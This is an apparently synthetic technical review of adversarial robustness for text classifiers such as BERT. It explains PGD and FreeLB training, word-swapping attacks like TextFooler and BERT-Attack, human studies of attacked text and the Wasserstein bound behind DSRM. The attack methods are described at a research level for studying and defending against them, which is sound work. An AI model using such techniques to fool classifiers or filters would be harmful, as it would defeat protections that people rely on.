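# Estimating adversarial loss from clean training data, without adversarial examples

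## Adversarial loss and how it is usually estimated

A model's adversarial loss is the average loss it would have if an attacker altered every input, within a stated limit, to make the loss as large as possible. Researchers use it to measure robustness and try to reduce it through adversarial training. Computing it exactly is impractical for most neural networks, so people usually estimate it by attacking the model and measuring how badly it performs. A smaller group of researchers tries to estimate it without attacks, from clean (unaltered) data, mostly by changing how much each training sample counts. For text classifiers, the main example is distribution shift risk minimization (DSRM), which Gao, Dou and colleagues introduced in *DSRM* (2023).

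A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a film review, computes one score per class, and returns the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. BERT-base, the language model used in most studies of textual robustness, has about 110 million parameters. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the scores are when the correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training samples.

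A model can have a low average loss and still be very fragile. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) took a review of a summer-camp film that a neural network had classed as negative with 99.8% confidence. They put a space inside "awful", dropped a letter from "cliches" and made a few similar edits, and the network then classed the review as positive with 81.0% confidence. An input changed slightly so that a model misjudges it is called an adversarial example.

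### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal of adversarial training into a form that most later work has adopted:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the change to the input, a list of numbers as long as $x$. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, which is the ordinary straight-line length when $p=2$ and the largest change to any single coordinate when $p=\infty$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a common budget is 8/255 with $p=\infty$, so each pixel value can change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging allowed change, chosen separately for each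 input with full knowledge of the model. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over pairs of inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution $P_0$. Everything to the right of $\min_\theta$ is the adversarial loss, often written $\rho(\theta)$, which training minimizes over $\theta$.

The label $y$ stays fixed while the input changes. This is reasonable only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough that a person would still give the changed input the same label. That assumption is much easier to defend for pixels than for words.

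For a linear classifier, a formula gives the inner maximum. If a score is $w \cdot x$ and $p=\infty$, the change that lowers it most is $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which lowers it by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A neural network has no such formula. Its loss has many separate peaks inside the allowed region, and the slope at $x$ need not point towards the highest. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) translates logic formulas with $m$ three-part clauses into small networks with a single hidden layer. The highest output of each network over a box of inputs equals $(m-u)/3$, where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment of true and false leaves unsatisfied. A program that always found the maximum quickly would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, and under standard assumptions random noise on every weight does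 not remove the difficulty. This result concerns the worst networks one could build, and how hard typical trained networks are is a separate, empirical question.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard substitute for the exact maximum is a local search called projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) For one input it goes like this:

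1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$ inside the allowed region around $x$.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: for each coordinate, how fast the loss rises as that coordinate rises.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If the result falls outside the allowed region, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
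5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, restart from other random points if time allows, and keep the point with the highest loss.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each pass computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Adversarial training runs this search on every batch of data and then updates $\theta$ on the altered inputs it finds. A search of $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes through the network, whereas ordinary training needs one. These extra passes are the main reason the method takes so much computation.

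PGD only visits allowed points, so the loss it finds cannot exceed the true maximum, and it is lower when the search stops at a lower local maximum. Averaging these losses over the data therefore gives a lower bound on the adversarial loss. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. The input is a single number $x$, and the classifier is linear with three classes. The loss rises as the input moves away from $x$ in either direction, but only the far left end of the allowed interval produces a wrong answer. A search that starts to the right of $x$ moves to the right end and stays there, where the input is still classified correctly. One random start finds the error half the time, and two starts find it 75% of the time.

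The size of the shortfall in practice depends heavily on the model. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient-based searches rarely miss much, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. Their conclusion has held up fairly well for networks trained against PGD. They reported 46% accuracy under attack for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues used a better-designed search to reduce the accuracy of the public challenge model from Mądry's laboratory to 44.03%.

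*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-tested several other defences with a search that does not rely on computed gradients. Accuracy for PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them, fell from 75% to below 10%, and accuracy for a denoising defence for the larger ImageNet photographs fell from 75% to zero. These models were as easy to fool as before; the defences had only made the errors harder for the usual attacks to find. The paper contrasts this with ordinary testing, where the loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the whole distribution. An estimate from attacks is "biased downwards", by an amount that nobody knows in advance.

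Verification programs instead bound adversarial loss from above, by proving that no allowed change to a given input can fool the model. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied both PGD and a verifier to 200 CIFAR-10 images and a network of about 2.5 million parameters. PGD failed to fool the network on 72.5% of the images, and the verifier proved robustness for 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. The true robust share lies between these two figures, with 18 images undecided. The network had been specially trained to make proofs easier.

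### What changes with text

PGD requires inputs that can change by small amounts, which words cannot do, since no word is a hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine". Trying every combination of substitutes is also infeasible, because a sentence with ten replaceable words and 50 candidates for each has about $10^{17}$ versions.

One way round this is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors a language model looks up for each word or piece of a word, because they can vary continuously. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) adds a small random perturbation to a sentence's embeddings and adjusts it with PGD steps to raise the loss. Each backward pass that computes the gradient for the perturbation also gives the gradient for the parameters, with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients over the $K$ steps and updates the model once, so the model trains on every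 perturbed version, whereas plain PGD training uses only the last. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary text more than security. The method is still in use, though the team in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) trained its smaller model with FreeLB but dropped it when training the larger one because of the extra passes.

Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversary in embedding space is strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can reach points that correspond to no word. But the budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far it can move. If the vectors of two synonyms lie further apart than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation can't reach a swap that a real attacker would make. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports results that fit this reading. Its variant, FreeLB++, drops the projection and takes more steps, so the perturbation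 is limited only by the number of steps times the step size. On AG News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic, BERT's accuracy against one word-swapping attack (TextFooler) rose from 31.6% with FreeLB to 51.5% with FreeLB++. Against another (BERT-Attack), it fell from 43.9% to 41.8%, so a wider search does not help against every attack.

The alternative is to train on sentences that an attack program has altered by swapping words. These at least consist of words, but the defender has to choose an attack beforehand, and the sentences are often poor.

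### Attacks and measures for text classifiers

Three attack programs recur in tests of text defences:

- **TextFooler**, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranks the words of a text by how much the prediction changes when each one is missing. It then replaces the most important with close synonyms, subject to checks on part of speech and sentence meaning.
- **BERT-Attack**, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, also looks for the vulnerable words first, but has a BERT language model propose replacements that suit the surrounding sentence.
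- **TextBugger** mixes word swaps with character-level damage such as inserted spaces, dropped or transposed letters, and a zero in place of an "o".

All three change words one at a time and keep the changes that work, so they can miss a successful combination, just as PGD can miss a maximum of the loss. Their limits also can't be converted into the training budget, which is a value of $\varepsilon$ for embeddings. For example, the 2021 benchmark that introduced FreeLB++ allows an attacker to alter at most 30% of the words in an AG News item, with up to 50 candidates per word and a minimum similarity to the original sentence.

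That benchmark also set out the measures that Gao and colleagues later used for DSRM. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts on which the attack succeeds, and attackers normally skip texts that the model already gets wrong. If a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack then flips 60 of those 90, clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 30%, and attack success rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%. A fourth measure, the average number of queries that the attacker sends to the model, roughly indicates the effort involved.

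If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the attack is perfect, the adversarial loss equals one minus the accuracy under attack. Real attacks miss some adversarial examples, so published accuracies tend to be too high.

### Estimating without attacked inputs

Each of these estimates starts by searching for altered inputs one at a time, so it requires the computation of that search and misses any harmful inputs the search fails to find. But the adversarial loss is an average over a whole distribution, and individual altered inputs matter only through that average. Gao and colleagues ask whether one could estimate the average directly, without computing any altered inputs.

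Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a branch of optimization for decisions under uncertain probabilities, suggests that adversarial loss can be estimated without adversarial examples. DRO considers every distribution $Q$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the observed data distribution $\hat P$, a collection called the ambiguity set, and trains against the worst one by minimizing $\max_{Q:\,d(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta,x,y)]$ over $\theta$. For example, if three samples have losses of 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2 with equal weights but 2.3 with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, even though the samples are unchanged. The radius $\varepsilon$ sets the degree of pessimism. One common choice of distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision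 Making* (2018) explains that, with this distance, a radius of zero gives the ordinary sample average and a large enough radius puts all the weight on the single worst possible case. Some other distances compare only the weights on the observed samples, so every distribution in the set is a reweighting of the existing data. The Wasserstein distance also allows distributions that contain inputs nobody has collected, including altered ones, and DSRM starts from this distance.

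## The cost and quality of adversarial text

Gao and colleagues estimate adversarial loss without adversarial examples because, they argue, finding the examples takes too much computation, and attack programs often write sentences that are ungrammatical or no longer mean what the originals meant. The objection about computation is well founded. Their complaint about quality is true of most word-swapping programs from 2018 to 2021, but it is less relevant to training than they suggest and hardly applies to the methods they compare DSRM with.

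### Computation

$k$-step PGD needs $k+1$ rounds of forward and backward passes per training step, including one for the final parameter update, so five-step PGD should take about six times as long as ordinary training. FreeLB needs only $k$ rounds.

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, timed several defences on RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT with 124 million parameters. The adversarial methods used five search steps. The datasets were SST2 (sentences from film reviews), MRPC (pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases) and SIQA (questions about social situations). The table gives each defence's training time as a multiple of ordinary training time.

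| Method | SST2 | MRPC | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| TAVAT (embedding perturbations with limits for each token) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Flooding-X (stops the training loss from falling too low) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Label smoothing (trains towards less than full certainty) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Temperature scaling (softens the predicted probabilities) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

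PGD's time on SST2 is close to the expected six, but its other two times are not, and FreeLB took about half as long as expected for five rounds. Counting passes is therefore only a rough guide to real times. Wang and Lin don't explain the spread.

Like DSRM, Flooding-X, label smoothing and temperature scaling use no adversarial examples, and they add at most 30% to training time. Gao and colleagues report that DSRM takes up to 70% less time than the best adversarial training, but a comparison of training time should also include these much faster methods.

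Five steps may be too few for good robustness. Gao and colleagues trained FreeLB on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, with varying numbers of steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at 20 steps against TextBugger, 30 against TextFooler and 40 against BERT-Attack. These peaks were 4 to 10 points above the best results of a ten-step search, but they reported that 30 steps took about ten times as long as usual. The best number of steps also depends on the attack, which a defender may not know in advance.

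The sweep doesn't separate the benefit of a longer search from the benefit of a larger perturbation. Each step moved the embeddings by 0.05, so 40 steps could move them a distance of 2.0, while the limits in the ten-step runs went up to 1.0. If the larger perturbation accounts for most of the benefit, fewer and longer steps might achieve the same robustness with much less computation.

Generating adversarial sentences takes far more computation than perturbing embeddings. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, trained BERT on AG News for two passes over the data in 19 minutes. Training on adversarial sentences generated along the way took 160 hours for 12 passes, about 84 times as long per pass. They also tried running TextFooler once over the whole training set beforehand, which produced 103,026 altered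 news items. This took 45 hours in all, most of it presumably spent on the attack. On Yelp customer reviews, they had to stop generating sentences after five passes because they ran out of computation.

### What readers make of the sentences

People who build attacks have usually asked a few readers to check the altered sentences. Jin and colleagues asked judges to rate 100 of TextFooler's texts from each of two datasets as similar to the originals (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average scores were 0.91 and 0.86. But Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that readers may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

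Hauser and colleagues therefore had people rate single substitutions. They attacked BERT with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS (which takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings) and BAE (which, like BERT-Attack, takes its candidates from a BERT model). For each program, they showed crowd workers 100 pairs of original and substitute words on their own, with ten raters per pair, and another 100 pairs within a short stretch of text, with five raters per pair. The raters scored their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In context, TextFooler's substitutions averaged 3.47, and only 24% scored above 5 (somewhat agree). BERT-Attack's averaged 2.55, with 7% above 5.

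Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues also estimated how many whole texts would pass. They called an attack valid only if every substitution would reach 5, and they multiplied the probabilities as though the substitutions were independent. If each substitution has a 24% chance of passing, two both pass about 6% of the time and three all pass about 1% of the time. Averaging over the numbers of words the attacks changed, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler attacks and 1% of BAE attacks were valid. Their much-quoted conclusion that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from this estimate.

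However, nobody rated whole texts, so the estimate depends on the independence assumption. If good substitutions cluster in certain texts, more attacks are valid than the multiplication implies. If each text's substitutions were either all good or all bad, about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too high, because readers probably tolerate several changes less well than one. Most of the attacks fail this test in either case.

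Preserving meaning may be too strict a test, because the definition of adversarial loss only requires the original label to remain correct, and a negative review can change its meaning considerably and still be negative. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people label more than 3,000 short reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews were original and others had been altered by one of nine word-swapping programs. The participants agreed with the dataset's label for 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues count the whole 28% disagreement on altered reviews as cases where an attack changed people's understanding. But participants also disagreed with the labels of 11% of the originals, so 17 points is a fairer estimate of the attacks' effect.

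Four programs appear in both studies:

| Program | Substitutions rated above 5 of 7, in context (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered texts that readers labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

The attacks rank in the same order in both columns, even though the questions and most of the data differ, but the levels are very far apart. Readers reject three quarters of TextFooler's substitutions as paraphrases, yet they recognize the sentiment of its texts almost as often as that of the originals, with no statistically significant difference. BAE's 55.4% is little better than chance, so a model that changes its answer on one of BAE's texts may well be responding correctly to the text's new meaning.

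The altered texts also look odd. The participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of them, compared with 21.4% of the originals, and they reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts. The researchers chose texts evenly across different amounts of alteration, so these averages may not match what an attack typically produces. Their nine programs did not include TextBugger.

### Why the substitutes are so often wrong

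Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause without human judges. They examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT model for AG News. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, which lists them separately for each sense of a word, but it ignores the senses. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a reasonable substitute, but "urge" belongs to another sense of "recommend". Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word. 75.4% came from a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb, which usually broke the grammar.

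The 75.4% figure probably overstates how many replacements changed the meaning, because a program predicted the sense of each word and WordNet distinguishes between closely related senses. As an example of a mismatch, Chiang and Lee cite a news item that began "Around the world", in which "cosmos" replaced "world". Most readers would still understand the item.

Programs that use a language model to generate candidates have a different problem, which is that few of the candidates are synonyms. When Chiang and Lee hid a word and took BERT's top 30 predictions for it, the 30 included an average of 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms. BERT is trained to predict words that fit the gap, and "good" and "bad" fit many of the same gaps.

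Attack programs usually check the text they produce, but Chiang and Lee found these checks weak. One common check turns the original and altered texts into vectors and requires the vectors to be similar. Attacks often set the similarity threshold at around 0.85 or lower, but replacing words with random common words still left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Chiang and Lee also put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct sentences, and LanguageTool, a grammar checker that some attacks rely on, reported 0.97 errors per sentence.

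Automatic checks of text quality are still in use. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that searches for fluent adversarial sentences by combining vector similarity, LanguageTool and a language model's estimate of how predictable the text is. The paper reports that a large language model rated the results as more faithful and readable than those of earlier attacks.

Adversarial text can be good, and some of it has improved. *PromptRobust* (2023) tuned several attacks on the instructions people give to language models, then asked five volunteers whether 100 altered instructions still meant the same. The volunteers accepted at least 85%. They judged whole texts, which tends to give higher scores than asking about single words. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that ranks a text's words by importance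 and has a large language model choose the replacements. Human raters and GPT-4 both preferred its output to that of older attacks by a wide margin.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) provides the most recent evidence, from an experiment in which people and language models completely rewrote personal statements under instructions to keep the meaning. Another 349 people judged how realistically each version followed from a short summary of the original. They rated the models' rewrites no worse than the originals but rated the human rewrites lower, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293. If a defender can obtain sentences this good, the main reason to train without them is cost.

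### Filtering out unnatural samples

Because the built-in checks let so much through, some researchers add their own filter. In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) trained a second BERT model to tell altered sentences from originals. They trained it first on sentences with random edits of the kind each attack makes, and then on successful adversarial examples. The model outputs an anomaly score, which is the estimated probability that a sentence is adversarial. They reran the attacks, allowing only sentences that scored below 0.5. On MR, another set of film-review sentences, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 80.5% to 35.2%, and BERT-Attack's fell from 84.7% to 13.9%.

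So the attacks leave traces that a classifier can learn. These traces don't necessarily make a sentence sound unnatural, because the filter's training labels recorded only whether a program had altered the sentence, not how well it read. The score also doesn't measure whether a sentence keeps its original meaning. For example, one attack that paraphrases whole sentences turned a line praising how closely a film "matched the spirit of a man and his work" into "There's rarely a film of a man and his job." The new sentence lost the praise but had an anomaly score of only 0.4%.

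The filter takes a lot of computation. Someone has to run each attack over the training data, train a second model in two stages, and run that model on every candidate sentence. The filter also mistakenly flagged some unaltered sentences, fewer than 10% on average but 18.9% in the version for TextFooler on SST2.

Wang and colleagues also built a defence around the filter. When the filter flags an input, the system rewords the input in three random ways and averages the classifier's predictions. To protect clean accuracy, they also train the classifier on reworded copies of the data, which takes six times as much computation. Leaving out the copies avoids the extra computation but lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

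Gao and colleagues describe this work as a way to select beneficial adversarial samples, and object that it makes adversarial training even slower. The objection about time is fair. But when Wang and colleagues selected extra training sentences, they kept the ones that the filter flagged as unnatural, on the theory that odd sentences add more variety. They made these by replacing 30% of the words in each MR sentence with random synonyms, repeating this until the filter flagged the result. BERT's clean accuracy was 86.4% without extra sentences, 87.1% with unselected ones and 88.3% with flagged ones. This experiment didn't measure robustness, but it doesn't support the idea that unnatural sentences are bad for training.

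### How far the objections reach

Gao and colleagues say that poor grammar and altered meaning make adversarial training less effective. They cite Hauser and colleagues and Chiang and Lee for the poor quality of the sentences, but neither shows that poor quality harms training. If anything, the training experiments by Hauser and colleagues suggest the opposite. They replaced up to 40% of the important words in each training text with loosely related ones, and conceded that the altered texts might not be valid inputs. TextFooler's success rate still fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp.

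Training on TextFooler's sentences lowered the attack's success rate to 56.2% on AG News but raised it to 95.1% on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the Yelp sentences were changed too little. On Yelp, 26% of the sentences differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. Altered sentences should also harm training when the change makes the original label wrong, because the model then learns a false answer, and this is a much more serious concern for BAE than for TextFooler.

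Training on clean data also doesn't remove invalid adversarial examples from the tests. Gao and colleagues measure DSRM's robustness with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, all at their default settings. If an attack turns a positive review into a negative one and the model correctly changes its prediction, the test counts this as a failure. Invalid examples therefore make a model look less robust than it is, the opposite of the bias from weak attacks.

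Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler compared each new version of a text with the previous version, so the text could drift far from the original. When they applied the same similarity threshold against the original, the success rate against ordinary BERT on AG News fell from 85.0% to 25.0%. With the strictest limits they tried, it was 7.5%. Their word-replacement training lowered the success rate by 33 points in the default test but by only 3 points in the strictest one. Both were reductions of about 40%, so the defence still helped against better sentences, but there were far fewer successful attacks to prevent. The same caution applies to gains of 20 or 30 points in a DSRM results table.

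The quality of test sentences matters more when a person will read them. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that a phishing message has to convince a person after it gets past the filter, so clumsy wording defeats its purpose. If no person reads the text, an attacker has little reason to care about grammar.

The objection about grammar doesn't apply to PGD, FreeLB and FreeLB++, because they perturb vectors rather than write sentences. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) call such training "implicit" and training on altered text "explicit", and they regard both as resource-intensive. Gao and colleagues apply the objection about grammar to both kinds, although the studies they cite examined only word-swapping programs. A better objection to implicit training is that the perturbed vectors may not correspond to anything an attacker could write. Wang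 and Lin give this as a common explanation for its limited success. Reweighted clean data avoids this problem, since every training input is a real sentence. But none of those sentences is altered, so there needs to be some other reason to expect that reweighting them will prepare a model for altered text.

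## From altered inputs to a shifted distribution

Gao and colleagues argue that if an attack moves each input only slightly, it also moves the data distribution only slightly, so the highest loss over all nearby distributions is at least as high as the adversarial loss. This is correct, and two other researchers had proved it six years earlier. But DSRM computes a simpler quantity than that highest loss, and the proof doesn't cover it.

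Two training points are enough to check every step by hand. Suppose that an input is a single number, and that the training set contains $x=2$ with label $+1$ and $x=-2$ with label $-1$. The model multiplies the input by a weight $w=1$ and predicts the sign of the result. Its loss is the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes:

$$L(w,x,y)=\ln\big(1+e^{-y\,w\,x}\big)$$

Both points have $y\,w\,x=2$, so each has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-2})=\ln 1.135=0.127$, which is also the average loss on clean data. The perturbation budget is $\varepsilon=1$.

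### The distribution of worst-case inputs

PGD searches for a damaging change to each input. Gao and colleagues start from an idealized version of this search, a function $f$ that sends every input to its worst allowed version:

$$f(x,y)=x+\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Such a function exists because the loss is continuous and the allowed region is closed and bounded, so the loss reaches a maximum there. If it does so at several points, $f$ can return any of them. Nobody can compute $f$ exactly for a large network, but the argument depends only on its existence.

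In the example, the loss rises as either point moves towards zero, so $f$ sends 2 to 1 and $-2$ to $-1$. The loss at both new positions is $\ln(1+e^{-1})=\ln 1.368=0.313$, which is the true adversarial loss.

With $f$ in hand, the inner maximum disappears from the formula for adversarial loss:

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\,L(\theta,f(x,y),y)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_f}\,L(\theta,x,y)$$

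Here $P_f$ is the distribution you get by drawing a sample from $P_0$, replacing its input with the worst version and keeping its label. In the example, $P_0$ puts half its probability at 2 and half at $-2$, while $P_f$ puts half at 1 and half at $-1$. The adversarial loss is therefore an ordinary average loss over $P_f$ instead of $P_0$. So far this is only a change of notation, since finding $P_f$ is as hard as finding $f$. To make it useful, we need to know how far $P_f$ can be from $P_0$.

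### Wasserstein distance and the lemma

Gao and colleagues measure this with the Wasserstein distance. A transport plan $\pi$ lists how much probability travels from each place $u$ to each place $v$, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\,\|u-v\|_p^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

For $p=1$, the transport cost is the average distance that probability mass moves. A larger $p$ gives more weight to long moves. As $p$ approaches infinity, only the longest move matters, however little mass moves that far, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

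One plan for the two points moves 2 to 1 and $-2$ to $-1$, an average distance of 1. Moving 2 to $-1$ and $-2$ to 1 instead would give an average distance of 3. The Wasserstein distance between $P_0$ and $P_f$ is therefore 1, which equals the budget $\varepsilon$.

The lemma in the DSRM paper states that this distance never exceeds the budget: $W_p(P_0,P_f)\le\varepsilon$. The proof takes two steps.

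1. The function $f$ supplies one possible transport plan, which sends each $x$ to $f(x,y)$. The cheapest plan can't cost more than this one.
2. $f$ moves no input further than $\varepsilon$. The $p$-th powers of the journeys therefore average at most $\varepsilon^p$, and the $p$-th root of that is $\varepsilon$.

In symbols,

$$W_p(P_0,P_f)\le\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\|x-f(x,y)\|_p^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

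Gao and colleagues then define the DSRM objective as the highest average loss over all distributions within $\varepsilon$ of $P_0$:

$$\rho_{DS}(\theta)=\max_{W_p(P_0,P_t)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\,L(\theta,x,y)$$

By the lemma, $P_f$ is one of these distributions. A maximum over a set is at least the value at any member, so $\rho(\theta)\le\rho_{DS}(\theta)$. If training makes $\rho_{DS}$ small, the adversarial loss must be small too.

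The argument works only if probability cannot move freely between labels, which the paper leaves implicit. Otherwise, the worst distribution could swap the two points' labels without moving either input, and the average loss would jump to $\ln(1+e^{2})=2.127$. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) and *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) both rule this out by treating points with different labels as infinitely far apart.

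### Earlier proofs, and how loose the bound can be

Staib and Jegelka's *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, presented at a 2017 conference, proves the same inequality with the same transport map. Gao and colleagues cite neither this paper nor the one by Sinha and colleagues. Staib and Jegelka's version is more complete, because it covers every order $p$ from 1 to infinity and also proves that the two losses are equal when $p=\infty$. In that case no part of the distribution may move further than $\varepsilon$, which is the same limit an ordinary attacker faces.

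For a finite $p$, the limit applies to an average over the whole distribution. Staib and Jegelka describe the worst case as one in which all points share a single budget. An attacker can leave robust inputs unchanged and use their share of the budget on vulnerable ones, so $\rho_{DS}$ can be much higher than the adversarial loss.

The two points are an extreme case when $p=1$. Kuhn and colleagues give a formula for losses that, like the logistic loss here, are convex and have a limited slope. If inputs can lie anywhere on the line, the worst average loss equals the clean average plus $\varepsilon$ times the steepest slope. The logistic loss with $w=1$ gets steeper as an input moves further onto the wrong side, and its slope approaches 1. The worst case is therefore

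$$0.127+1\times1=1.127.$$

No distribution reaches this value, but some get arbitrarily close by moving a small share of the probability a long way. Moving a tenth of the probability from 2 to $-8$, a distance of 10, uses the whole budget, since $0.1\times10=1$. The loss at $-8$ is 8.000, so the average loss is $0.9\times0.127+0.1\times8.000=0.914$. Moving a hundredth of the probability to $-98$ instead gives $0.99\times0.127+0.01\times98=1.106$. The average approaches 1.127 as the share shrinks and the distance grows to use the whole budget.

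So the bound holds, but it is 3.6 times the true adversarial loss and relies on large changes to the inputs. With $p=2$, moving a point uses budget in proportion to the square of the distance, and in this example splitting the budget unevenly does not increase the loss. The worst case moves both points by 1, which gives 0.313, equal to the adversarial loss. How much the bound overstates the loss therefore depends heavily on $p$, which Gao and colleagues leave open.

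A looser bound can also be a worse training target. Staib and Jegelka trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against the worst nearby distribution and against ordinary attacks. When they tested all the networks with an ordinary multi-step attack, the one trained on that kind of attack made the fewest errors. Training and testing on the same kind of attack gave it an advantage. But they also suggest that their algorithm may have missed the worst distribution, or that training the other networks to resist a stronger adversary may have reduced their protection against ordinary attacks.

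None of this work avoids altered inputs. Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed radius with a penalty $\gamma$ on movement, which turns the search over distributions into a separate search for each sample:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{L(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

Here $z_0$ is a training sample, $z$ is an altered version and $c$ is the cost of moving from one to the other. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, this expression has only one peak, so gradient steps reliably find it. The method then gives a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss, but the limit is useful only for small perturbations. The worst distribution it finds consists of the training samples, each moved to a new position, and these moved samples are adversarial examples. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual, about the same as other adversarial training, so describing the attack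 as a shift of the distribution doesn't by itself save computation.

### Keeping only the training samples

DSRM saves the search at the next step. A program can't examine every nearby distribution, so Gao and colleagues estimate $\rho_{DS}$ from the $n$ samples they have:

$$\rho_{DS}(\theta)\approx\max_{W_p(P_0,P_t)\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_t(x_i)\,L(\theta,x_i,y_i)$$

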